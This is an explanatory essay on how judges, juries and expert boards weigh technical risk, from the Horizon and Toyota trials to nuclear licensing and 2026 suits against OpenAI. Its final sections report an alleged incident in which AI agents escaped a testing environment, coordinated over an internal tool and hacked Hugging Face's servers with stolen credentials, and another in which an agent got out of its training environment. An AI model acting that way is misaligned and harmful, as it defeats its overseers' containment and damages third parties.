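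Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The skid mark shows she was trying to stop, but a driver who wrongly believes her foot is on the brake might also pull the parking brake when the car keeps going. Critics of Barr's theory point out that his colleague flipped the bit on purpose. Without knowing how often bits flip by themselves in a moving Camry, nobody can say whether such flips would cause hundreds of crashes or none. A Camry's brakes can normally stop the car even with the throttle wide open, although pumping the pedal weakens them.

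The theory also doesn't easily explain why the throttle was open. The failure could get past the second chip only if Bookout was braking when Task X died. But a driver who is braking has normally taken her foot off the accelerator, so the throttle should have frozen nearly closed. The theory seems to need a further step, such as a second corrupted value that opened the throttle. Barr thought memory corruption could do that too, but each extra step makes the explanation less likely.

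Pedal error probably explains most reports of sudden acceleration, but that doesn't settle what happened in one car, just as Horizon's overall reliability did not settle what happened in one branch. Barr also warned that the crash recorders were poor evidence against his theory, since a recorder could go on storing old pedal data after a software task had stopped running.

Toyota began settling hundreds of other injury claims soon afterwards. In March 2014 it agreed to pay the US government $1.2 billion and admitted misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, but the admission did not cover the electronics.

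### What made the difference

Two weeks before the *Bookout* verdict, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over the death of Noriko Uno, whose 2006 Camry had accelerated into a tree. Her family's lawyers argued mainly that the car should have had a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. Adding that case gives five trials to compare:

| Trial | Who decided | What the challenger had | Main question | Fault found? |
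|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castleton, 2007 | Judge | No lawyer or expert | Did he owe the money? | No |
| Misra, 2010 | Jury | An expert without the error log | Did she steal? | No |
| Horizon, 2019 | Judge | A funder, an expert and Fujitsu's records | Could bugs cause shortfalls? | Yes |
| Uno, 2013 | Jury | An argument about a missing feature | Did the car need a brake override? | No |
| Bookout, 2013 | Jury | A long review of the code | Did a defect cause this crash? | Yes |

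Judges and juries each reached both outcomes, so the type of adjudicator does not explain the results. Castleton and Bates each argued their case before a single High Court judge, but Bates's group could pay for an expert who knew how to use the error log. Time also helped, since more than two years passed between the first request for the log and the disclosure of the incident reports it referred to. The jury in *Bookout* likewise heard from people who had spent far longer studying the code than any one family could have afforded.

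NASA's study is the best evidence against this explanation. NASA had money, skilled engineers, ten months and the source code, and found no electronic cause. This may be partly because Toyota gave it wrong information about the memory. NASA also had a harder task than the jury. It was looking for a fault that would explain real incidents and the traces they left, while the jury only had to decide which of two explanations of one crash was more likely. NASA may also have been right about the accidents and the jury wrong. The case for a fault in Horizon is much stronger, because the company that ran the system had recorded the faults and the Post Office's own expert accepted many of them.

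Five trials are too few to separate the causes, especially since money, time and access tend to occur together. The cases are also famous, and a trial in which a well-funded challenger examined sound software and found nothing wrong would probably have attracted less attention.

The type of adjudicator did affect how far missing evidence could be pursued. Fraser managed the Horizon litigation for more than two years. When the Post Office's explanations for its missing documents did not make sense, he could order a witness statement, and when that was unsatisfactory, he could say so and read the contract with Fujitsu himself. A jury is present only for the trial, so it has to rely on whatever a judge made the parties disclose beforehand. Fraser also gave his reasons in more than 1,000 paragraphs and a technical appendix, so an engineer who disagrees with him about a particular bug can find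 the passage and say why.

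## Specialist boards, agency judges and other expert adjudicators

The Horizon and Toyota trials depended largely on who had studied the software and could explain it to a judge or jury. Adjudicators who already understood the technology would need less explanation and might be harder to mislead. But people who call for an "independent expert body" usually want three things from it, and few bodies offer all three.

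Three qualities matter in an adjudicator. The first is independence from the parties, so that nobody deciding the case stands to gain from the result. The second is independence from the agency that brings the case, so that the company's accusers don't also decide whether they were right. In California's case against Tesla, the judge came from a separate state office, but the DMV, which had accused the company, made the final decision. The third is technical expertise. A federal judge has both kinds of independence but rarely any training in engineering, while an engineer with 30 years in the industry may hope to work for the company again.

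### Nuclear licensing boards

A board that decides on a nuclear licence is the closest precedent for testing a developer's claim about the future. It has to judge what might go wrong at a plant that hasn't been built yet, while most courts examine what has already gone wrong.

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board usually consists of one lawyer and two scientific or technical experts, a mix that the NRC says comes from the Atomic Energy Act. The judges are NRC employees and the agency's commissioners can overrule them, but law and agency policy make them independent of the commissioners and separate from the agency's staff. The staff take part in hearings as a party and normally support the applicant, because by then the applicant has made the changes they spent years requesting. The commissioners' own independence is less secure than it was. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them,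 Christopher Hanson, who said he was removed without cause.

To challenge a facility's safety before a board, an opponent must submit a contention that identifies a specific problem, supports it with facts or expert opinion, and shows a real dispute with something in the application. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Reconsideration Motion)* (2005) explains that the applicant has the ultimate burden of proof, but that the board holds hearings only on issues an opponent raises, and that the opponent must first produce some evidence on them.

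The order comes from the case of Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies that applied in 1997 to store used nuclear fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles from Salt Lake City. The group planned to keep the fuel in the open in up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks, each nearly 20 feet high. The State of Utah and other opponents filed some 125 contentions. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision (Regarding “Credible Accidents”)* (2003), most failed for lack of support, ended without a hearing or were settled. Four reached the main trial in 2002, and one of those was settled partway through. The trial took 45 days and included nearly 40 witnesses.

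### The chance of an F-16 hitting the casks

The hardest contention concerned aircraft. Pilots from Hill Air Force Base made about 7,000 flights a year down Skull Valley in F-16s, which have only one engine. A nuclear facility has to withstand any accident that is "credible", meaning likely enough to plan for. The cutoff for a reactor was about 1 in 10 million per year. During this case, the commissioners set the cutoff for fuel storage at 1 in a million per year, reasoning that a cask accident would do less harm.

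All sides accepted the NRC's standard formula for the yearly probability of a crash into a site:

P = C × N × A / w

C is how often F-16s crash per mile they fly, N is how many of them pass in a year, A is the site's effective area in square miles, and w is how many miles wide the airway is. The effective area is larger than the ground the casks occupy, because a plane coming in at a shallow angle can hit a tall cask that it would otherwise pass over. The parties and the board used these values:

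| Factor | Company | Utah | NRC staff | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, crashes per 100 million miles | 2.736 | 4.10 | 2.736 | 2.736 |
| N, flights per year | 5,870 | 7,040 | 3,520 | 7,040 |
| A, square miles | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| w, miles | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| P, chances in a million per year | 2.15 | 7.72 | 1.29 | 4.29 |

On the board's figures, C × N gives about 0.000193 crashes a year for each mile of the route. A / w gives 0.0223, the share of those crashes that would hit the site. Multiplying the two gives an annual chance of 4.29 in a million, or about one crash at the site every 233,000 years.

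The board chose each value separately and did not side with either party on all of them. For the crash rate, Utah wanted to use the F-16's whole service life. It argued that aircraft crash more often when they are new and when they are old, so the company's ten-year sample covered only the years with lower crash rates. The board accepted the theory but saw no sign of such a rise in the F-16's records, so it used the company's figure.

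Nobody had counted the flights down the valley, so everyone estimated them from records of a larger airspace. The board preferred the latest year's higher figure to a two-year average because a safety assessment should use cautious values. It then added 17.4% for extra planes due at the base.

The NRC staff had halved the number of flights, reasoning that half the planes in each formation flew too far east to threaten the site. The board noticed an error that a jury might well have missed. The staff had still spread the remaining planes across the airway's full ten-mile width. Excluding the eastern half of the airway means halving its width as well as the number of flights, which returns the probability to its original value.

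The valley's usable airspace was about ten miles wide, but pilots kept away from the mountains on one side and restricted airspace on the other. The board settled on a width of six miles, because confining the same flights to a narrower corridor puts more of them near the casks.

### Whether pilots would steer away

Even the company's own values gave a probability more than twice the limit. It therefore proposed a fifth factor, R, for the chance that a pilot about to eject would fail to steer the plane away from the casks. The company said that pilots would be in control in 90% of crashes, and that those in control would avoid the site 95% of the time:

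R = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

Multiplying the board's 4.29 by 0.145 gives 0.62, which would have passed. The board accepted the 90%, though it thought the evidence favored the company "just barely". The case then depended on the 95% figure for how often pilots in control would avoid the site. With the board's other values, that figure had to be at least 85% to bring the probability below 1 in a million.

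The company relied mainly on three retired senior Air Force officers, none of whom had ever ejected from a plane. They pointed to clear weather, enough time to act, and excellent training. Utah's expert, a former F-16 pilot, said that clouds or the plane's own nose could hide the site, and that pilots trying to restart an engine lose track of time. Utah also submitted an Air Force training video about Colonel Frank Bernard, who had kept working on his failed engine until he was 170 feet above the ground, although the manual sets the minimum for ejecting at 2,000 feet. The Air Force had made the video because well-trained pilots kept making such mistakes.

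The company also offered accident reports, but only 15 of the 121 supported its claim about steering away. Investigators had written the reports to explain why planes crashed, and many didn't mention whether the pilot had tried to avoid anything. The board read them itself and quoted from 40 that described pilot errors in other phases of flight.

The staff told the board that the pilots' failure rate hardly mattered, because varying it twentyfold, from 1% to 20%, barely changed the result. The board replied that this was the same as varying the success rate from 80% to 99%, which left out the lower rates Utah was worried about.

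The board found only that the company had not proved pilots would almost always steer away, not that they would usually fail to. A developer who says that human reviewers will catch 95% of an AI system's dangerous actions makes the same sort of claim, and retired reviewers' confidence in their colleagues would be equally weak evidence for it.

### The company wins on a narrower question

The company then argued that the rule concerned accidents that release radiation, and that a crash into the site might not break open the steel canister inside a cask. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum (Providing a Publicly-Available Version of Today’s Board Decision)* (2005), the company set out to show that at least 80% of crashes would leave the canister intact. The probability of a crash that broke open a canister would then be at most 20% of 4.3 in a million, or 0.86 in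 a million. After a 16-day hearing in 2004, the board agreed by two votes to one. It kept its estimate of the crash probability and multiplied it by a new factor, although the decision is often described as a reversal.

Judge Peter Lam, a technical member who had sat through both hearings, dissented. The company's best estimate was 0.74 in a million, and he thought a margin of 26% below the limit was too thin for such poor data. Only 15 of the 57 past crashes the company used had a documented impact speed, and its experts had estimated the other speeds statistically. When the board asked for a calculation from the 15 alone, the result was above the limit, although it was also very unreliable with so few crashes.

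Lam also objected to the company's test for when steel fails. In all three sides' simulations, the worst crash analysed stretched the canister's steel to at most about an eighth of its measured breaking point. Utah wanted a much stricter limit, taken from a Department of Energy standard for designing structures. The majority thought a limit meant for designing buildings couldn't show when a canister would break. Lam thought the stricter limit was a sensible allowance for bad welds, manufacturing mistakes and other unknowns.

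The majority's best argument was that the calculation treated every crash as a direct hit. One expert roughly estimated that this alone overstated the danger fivefold. The majority also gave some informal credit for the pilots steering away, which the board had refused to quantify two years earlier. So the experts on the board disagreed about how much caution the gaps in the data required, and more engineering knowledge would not necessarily have settled that disagreement.

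Utah then argued that a crash could knock away a cask's concrete without piercing the canister, so that more radiation would escape through the canister's walls. All three judges ruled that Utah had not properly raised this problem in the aircraft dispute, so the decision doesn't cover it. They suggested a way for the commissioners to have it examined outside the hearing. The board also left out deliberate attacks, which the NRC deals with separately. Because of these two omissions, the decision doesn't prove that the casks were safe from aircraft.

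In September 2005 the commissioners rejected Utah's appeals and authorised the licence by three votes to one, according to the NRC (2005). The case had produced more than 40 published decisions by the board and more than 30 by the commissioners. Nobody built the facility. The Interior Department refused to approve the lease and a right-of-way. A court overturned those refusals, but the department never issued new decisions. In December 2012 the company asked to give up its licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Cancellation leaves no options for US waste*.

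### Autism claims in the vaccine court

The US vaccine court rules on past injuries, but it shows how a specialist body can handle thousands of claims that rest on the same science. Since 1988, people who believe a vaccine injured them have generally had to bring their claim to this part of the Court of Federal Claims before they can sue a manufacturer. They have to prove only that the vaccine probably caused the injury, not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards and for the lawyers of people who lose, if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

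The adjudicators are called special masters. The court's judges appoint them, so they are independent of the health department, which is the defendant. They are lawyers and are not required to have medical training, although they see far more medical evidence than an ordinary judge does.

By the late 2000s more than 5,000 families had filed claims that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The court let a committee of the families' lawyers choose test cases for two general theories instead of hearing each claim. One theory was that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, weakened children's immune systems, so that the measles virus in the MMR vaccine survived in the gut and damaged the brain. The other was that mercury from thimerosal damaged the brain by itself. Three special masters each decided one case on each theory.

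The record on the MMR theory included nearly four weeks of testimony, about 50 expert reports and more than 900 articles. The most important physical evidence came from a laboratory in Dublin that said it had found measles virus in the gut of Michelle Cedillo, the child in one of the test cases. The government called Stephen Bustin, an expert in the laboratory's method. Measles virus contains RNA and no DNA, so the test has to convert RNA into DNA to detect it. Bustin had examined the laboratory's records for a lawsuit in Britain, and he testified that it had reported measles even in samples for which it had skipped the conversion. Whatever it was detecting could not have been measles virus and was probably contamination.

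Large studies had also found no link between the vaccines and autism. The families replied that such studies could miss an effect confined to a small group of children. That is true, but it doesn't show that such a group exists, and the families had the burden of proof.

The special masters rejected the MMR theory in all three cases in February 2009 and the thimerosal theory in all three in March 2010. George Hastings, who decided the Cedillo case, wrote that the case was not close. Higher courts upheld the two MMR decisions that reached them. The findings did not formally bind the other families, who could have brought new evidence, but most of their claims ended without an award.

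The process worked well partly because the science was strong and independent of the defendant. Researchers in several countries had studied hundreds of thousands of children. If the only data had come from the manufacturers, the special masters' experience would have been much less useful. The families could also afford to present a serious case, because they didn't have to pay for their own experts even if they lost.

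### Zen Magnets

In 2012 the staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a US regulator, asked for a recall of small, powerful magnets sold by Zen Magnets, a Denver company. If a child swallows two, they can pull together through the walls of the intestine and tear holes in it. The company said it sold the magnets for adults and older children, with clear warnings.

Dean Metry, an agency judge borrowed from the Coast Guard, heard the evidence. In March 2016 he ruled mostly for the company, holding that the magnets were not defective when they came with proper warnings and age limits. The CPSC's staff appealed to the agency's commissioners. In October 2017 the commissioners overruled Metry and ordered a recall because they did not believe warnings could keep loose magnets away from children.

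The same agency had also banned such magnets through a general rule in 2014, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2016 because the agency had not properly worked out its costs and benefits. Some of the commissioners who voted for the rule later decided the company's case. In June 2018 a federal judge in Colorado, R. Brooke Jackson, threw out the recall order because of what one commissioner, Robert Adler, had said about magnets when voting for the rule. Jackson thought an outsider could conclude that Adler had already made up his mind. He rejected similar complaints about two other commissioners.

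An appeals court disagreed in 2020 and held that Adler's participation had not been unfair. The company recalled its magnets in 2021, nine years after the case began.

An agency's leaders commonly make rules, approve prosecutions and decide appeals, and the Supreme Court has long allowed them to do all three. An official who has spent years studying a hazard will have opinions about it, and those opinions are part of the expertise that justifies having the agency decide. But only Metry had watched the witnesses, and the people who overruled him led the agency that had accused the company. That gave the company's customers a reason to doubt the decision, even if it was right about the magnets.

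### When a company can insist on a jury

The Supreme Court limited federal agency tribunals in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors. An SEC judge heard the case, and the agency fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in cases like those that common-law courts used to hear, and the Court found that this case qualified because securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud and fines are meant to punish.

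Congress can still let agencies decide some disputes over what the Court calls public rights, such as disputes about immigration and government benefits. The Court also left standing a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace-safety rules, which it described as detailed technical standards with no equivalent in the common law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling threatened the powers of many other agencies.

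Under this distinction, a federal tribunal of experts can probably still refuse a developer a licence, because the developer is asking for permission rather than being punished. An agency that wants to fine a developer for lying about safety will probably have to go to federal court, where the developer can demand a jury. It is less clear whether an agency could itself impose fines for breaking a detailed testing rule. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to the states, so *Jarkesy* does not stop a state from using its own agency judges.

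### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an aerospace laboratory, wanted expert judges who had no power over policy. In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), he complained that scientists who advise governments mix what they know with what they want. A task force he led developed the idea in *The Science Court Experiment* (1976).

An agency facing a disputed decision would first identify the factual questions. An advocate for each side would submit precise factual statements, which the other side could accept or challenge. The advocates would then argue over the challenged statements and cross-examine each other. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the dispute. They would publish their view of the facts and the remaining uncertainty, without making a recommendation.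 Elected officials would then decide what to do.

Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin replied that facts and values can't be fully separated. Someone has to choose which questions the court will hear, and that choice can favour one side. How much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. Others feared that a court's announcement would make an uncertain answer look final, or that advocates would exaggerate disagreements that scientists could have resolved by talking.

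Private Fuel Storage supports both Kantrowitz and his critics. The board could judge how likely a crash was without deciding where the country should keep its nuclear waste, a question it expressly left to others. But the commissioners' choice of limit mattered as much as any evidence about F-16s. The company's estimate of 0.74 in a million was more than seven times the limit for reactors, 1 in 10 million, and would have failed under it. And Lam disagreed with his colleagues partly about how cautious to be, which is a value judgement within a technical finding.

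Minnesota came close to trying the idea in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. The governor offered a science court on its health effects, but the farmers wanted to argue about more than health, and the sides never agreed on terms. No federal agency set up a permanent court either. Officials could already ask the National Academy of Sciences for a report without having to organise a public dispute. From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health held conferences with some of the same features, at which a panel heard experts and wrote a statement on a medical question. Kantrowitz later ran small trials of a simpler procedure at Dartmouth College, including one on missile defence.

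### Capture, cost and the public

The same parties, mostly companies, appear before a specialist body year after year. This can lead to capture, in which a body that is supposed to check an industry starts to share its outlook. Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to review the regulation of railways and abolished it three years later, after many people concluded that it favoured the railways. An AI tribunal might be especially prone to capture, because many of the people who best understand advanced models work for a developer or may want to. Using judges from neighbouring fields, as Kantrowitz proposed, would help, but the tribunal would lose some expertise.

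The licensing boards are some evidence that capture is avoidable. In 2003 the board ruled against both the applicant and the NRC's staff, and explained the staff's mistakes in detail. But it had the help of a state government, Utah, which pointed them out. In 2005 the board ruled against Utah but praised its "extraordinarily valuable contribution" and said the issue would have had much less scrutiny without it. Few challengers could pay for experts, simulations and lawyers over eight years. A rule on costs like the vaccine court's would help them, but Congress has barred the NRC from paying opponents' expenses since the early 1990s. Delay also costs companies money, and some will abandon a sound project rather than wait.

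Ordinary people have little part in these proceedings. Residents near Skull Valley could make statements to the board, which could prompt it to ask questions but did not count as evidence. The 2004 hearing was closed to the public because details of how fast a plane must be going to break a canister might help terrorists. Utah's lawyers took part and saw everything, but the public received 13 pages of reasoning on the main issue instead of 43. Public Citizen's *Despite Unanswered Questions, Nuclear Agency’s Licensing Board Approves Nuclear Waste Dump* called the result a "sanitized version". A tribunal that examined ways around an AI model's safeguards might have to exclude the public for the same reason.

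## Asking a court to act on a risk before the harm occurs

Private Fuel Storage needed a licence, so a board had to judge its safety claims before it could store any spent nuclear fuel. The United States doesn't require a licence to train an AI model. People who think a planned model is too dangerous can sue after it hurts someone, or ask a court for an injunction now. In 2026 at least ten states and four nonprofits asked for injunctions, and some want judges to stop the development of new models.

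### What a claimant has to show

Suppose Ana Ruiz had never crashed, but had read that her car's software ignores parked trucks and wanted a judge to stop the carmaker from releasing the next version. Her case would be harder to manage than the original because she would have no crash logs, no medical bills, and no evidence that she would be the one who gets hurt. After an injury, a judge knows who has a grievance, which events to investigate, and roughly how much money would compensate the injured person.

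To sue in federal court, Ruiz first needs standing. She must show that her injury is actual or imminent, that the defendant is responsible for it, and that a ruling could help. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a man unconscious at a traffic stop. The Supreme Court refused him an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again, though he could still seek damages. Later rulings require that a future injury be "certainly impending" or that there be at least a "substantial risk" of it.

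The federal District Court in Hawaii applied this rule in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show "comprehensive safety measures". OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm", according to MLex (2025). The court relied on earlier rulings that neither broad concern nor expertise gives a person standing, and did not decide whether AI policy is a matter for judges at all. Hunt then amended the complaint and asked for an injunction again.

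If Ruiz wants an order before trial, she must also pass the four-part test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). She has to show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order would serve the public. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. The Supreme Court rejected as too lenient a lower court's standard that required only a possibility of such harm.

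A claimant can do well on one part of the test for an injunction and still lose. When Elon Musk tried to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, the judge wrote that the balance of equities would favour him if the founders had created a charitable trust, as *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* explains. She refused the injunction because she was not convinced that he had standing to enforce such a trust.

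In 1986 Richard Posner, an appeals judge, had put the balancing into a formula, which weighs the two possible mistakes in the same way as the formula for choosing a standard of proof. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

Here P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, and Hp and Hd are the harms a wrong ruling would cause the plaintiff and the defendant. Under this formula, a large enough Hp can justify an order even when P is small, but it usually can't under *Winter*, because the harm itself has to be likely.

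Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within about a week a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could name the person, the victim and the account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

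State courts set their own standing rules, and they sometimes stop a nuisance before it does serious damage. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine in Wilsonville and remove the waste. The company had its permits, but experts testified that the ground would subside and let the chemicals escape. The majority required the harm to be "highly probable". Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough if the harm would be severe. His approach would help anyone suing over catastrophic AI risk much more than the majority's would.

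### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The hardest test of these rules involved the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built to smash protons together at very high energies. Some people feared it would create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over CERN's particle collider. According to Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, Sancho argued that the US government had failed to study the collider's environmental impact or follow Europe's precautionary principle. Wagner conceded that the court had no jurisdiction over CERN unless CERN agreed. ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs Want to Stop Particle Accelerator and Earth's Oblivion* reports that he wanted an order to stop the Energy Department and Fermilab, an American laboratory, from supplying materials and help.

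The judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that the environmental law didn't apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. In August 2010, when the collider had been producing collisions for months, an appeals court ruled that Wagner also lacked standing, because his fear was speculative and the lack of an environmental study would not cause the destruction he feared.

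CERN has immunity from suits in its member states (MIT Technology Review, *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*, 2010), so opponents brought cases against other parties. Germany's Constitutional Court refused in 2010 to make the German government intervene, because the woman who asked had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. It held that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving one. None of these courts heard the physicists testify.

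### How a judge might assess experts who say "impossible"

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge should do if such a suit got past the question of jurisdiction. He thinks the usual legal tools fail. Screening experts by their error rates is no use when the error could happen only once, and balancing the harms does not work well either, as a calculation shows.

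Suppose delaying the collider would cost $1 billion. In a book on catastrophes, Posner valued the human race at $600 trillion. At that value, the judge should stop the collider if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 600,000. If the judge instead counts 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the threshold falls to 1 in 80 million. Counting future generations pushes the threshold towards zero, and the judge would then have to halt any project for which someone could describe a frightening enough disaster.

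Johnson's alternative runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge cannot check the physics.
2. A judge cannot simply trust the physicists, because most people who understand the question have some stake in the collider.
3. The harm would be so great that even a small chance of the physicists being wrong matters.
4. The judge can assess that chance by examining how settled the theory is, how careful the work was, and what pressures the people who did it were under.
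5. A court can therefore review the risk without deciding the physics, and should not dismiss it merely because experts call it impossible.

The first premise is too pessimistic. Mr Justice Fraser had no training in accounting software, yet he worked through Fujitsu's error log with two experts. A judge could also follow much of the argument for the collider's safety, though probably not the calculations it relies on.

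Someone who has spent twenty years waiting for a collider to start is not a neutral witness about whether to start it, but outsiders can check some of the arguments. CERN's 2003 safety study relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once, which nobody has observed. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered an argument that would hold even if that theory was wrong. Cosmic rays have been hitting dense, dead stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars would no longer exist, but astronomers who have never worked for CERN can still observe them.

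Johnson treats the changing arguments as a reason for suspicion. The changes do show that the earlier assurances were less secure than they sounded, but they also show that physicists responded to their critics by finding a better argument, which a worried judge should want them to do.

The third premise is the most valuable, and other researchers have made it precise. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's tiny probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound:

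P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, a hundred times the physicists' own figure.

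This also shows what is wrong with the fourth premise. Evidence about incentives and sloppy work can help a judge guess how often such arguments are flawed, but not how likely a disaster is if this one is flawed. That second probability, the 1 in 10,000, matters just as much to the result, and the judge has to go back to the physics to estimate it. Nearly every large project also employs experts who want it to go ahead, so a judge who relied on bias alone could not distinguish the risk of the collider from that of a bridge.

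Johnson's method therefore seems better suited to deciding whether to order an independent review than whether to stop the machine. If everyone vouching for a project works on it, a judge could appoint outside scientists, as Judge Pointer did in the breast implant litigation, before trying to weigh other interests against the possible end of the world.

Unlike CERN's physicists, who said that the danger was not real, the heads of AI companies have repeatedly said that the danger from their technology is real.

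### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the new suits refer to the same incident. OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its AI had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI accepts that the attack happened, but the claims that it should have foreseen the attack and that it misled people about its controls are still only allegations.

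WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Florida's version, which is the more detailed. In that version, OpenAI had been training agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to keep trying even when a task had no legitimate solution. From May, groups of agents used an internal program called Artifactory to message one another, and eventually reached the internet through it. They sent so many messages that the system crashed, and OpenAI patched the flaw.

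A new group of agents started work on July 8 and soon rediscovered the trick. Part of their evaluation ran on Hugging Face's servers, and more than 500 of the agents helped break into them. Hugging Face's staff watched the attack but could not stop it, even by destroying some of their own servers. The attack ended on July 12, and nobody has established why.

California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company, days later.

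No court has made a finding in any of the four sets of suits below.

| Plaintiff | Main allegation | What it would have to prove | Order it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI sells a dangerous product as safe | For a temporary order, a substantial likelihood of winning | No new models without independent approval, and limits on ChatGPT |
| Eight states | OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents | That the claims were deceptive | Penalties, an end to misleading claims, and limits on self-improving models |
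| Four nonprofits | Five developers are building systems they cannot control | An unlawful or unfair practice that cost the groups money or property | A halt to new models |
| California | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper controls and misled the public | Deceptive assurances, or an unreasonable interference with the public's rights | Better monitoring and containment, penalties, and loss of profits |

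### Florida's motion

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, and on September 28 asked for a temporary injunction. The state wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop calling it safe or reliable, and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The boldest request would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", in the words of WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

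Florida argues that it need not prove irreparable harm. It says a state enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions, as Florida's consumer-protection act does, has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. Many state courts accept some version of this argument, reasoning that the legislature has already decided that breaking the law harms the public. In California's weaker version, the state's likely success creates a presumption of public harm that the defendant can rebut.

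The federal rule is stricter. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency seeking an injunction must pass the traditional test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. So it may matter that a federal judge sent the case against OpenAI back to state court in September, after OpenAI had moved it to federal court in July (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

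Even if Florida is right about the test, its argument doesn't cover everything the state is asking for. The consumer-protection act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. If OpenAI deceives parents about ChatGPT, the judge can presume that the deception is harmful and forbid it. But training an unreleased model deceives nobody in Florida, so the state's request about training has to rest on its claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance, or on a broad reading of "unfair", and a judge may want evidence of the harm after all. On that harm, the state's lawyers wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept an agent from shutting down a power grid, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

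Independent approval is also hard to order, because an injunction has to be specific enough for the defendant to know how to obey it. Somebody would have to choose the approver, decide what it may examine, and set the required level of safety, and a judge who did all that would in effect be setting up a small licensing agency.

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's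 AI division*.

### The eight states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the suits, because the states share the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety while its chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

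These are mostly ordinary consumer-protection cases about harm that the states say has already happened, so they are easier for a court to handle than Florida's request about future models. But one remedy the states seek would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values", as the Hindustan Times puts it. There is no accepted test for that, and proving that ChatGPT misled parents would not provide one. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

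With Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. They could disagree, and a finding in one would not necessarily bind the others.

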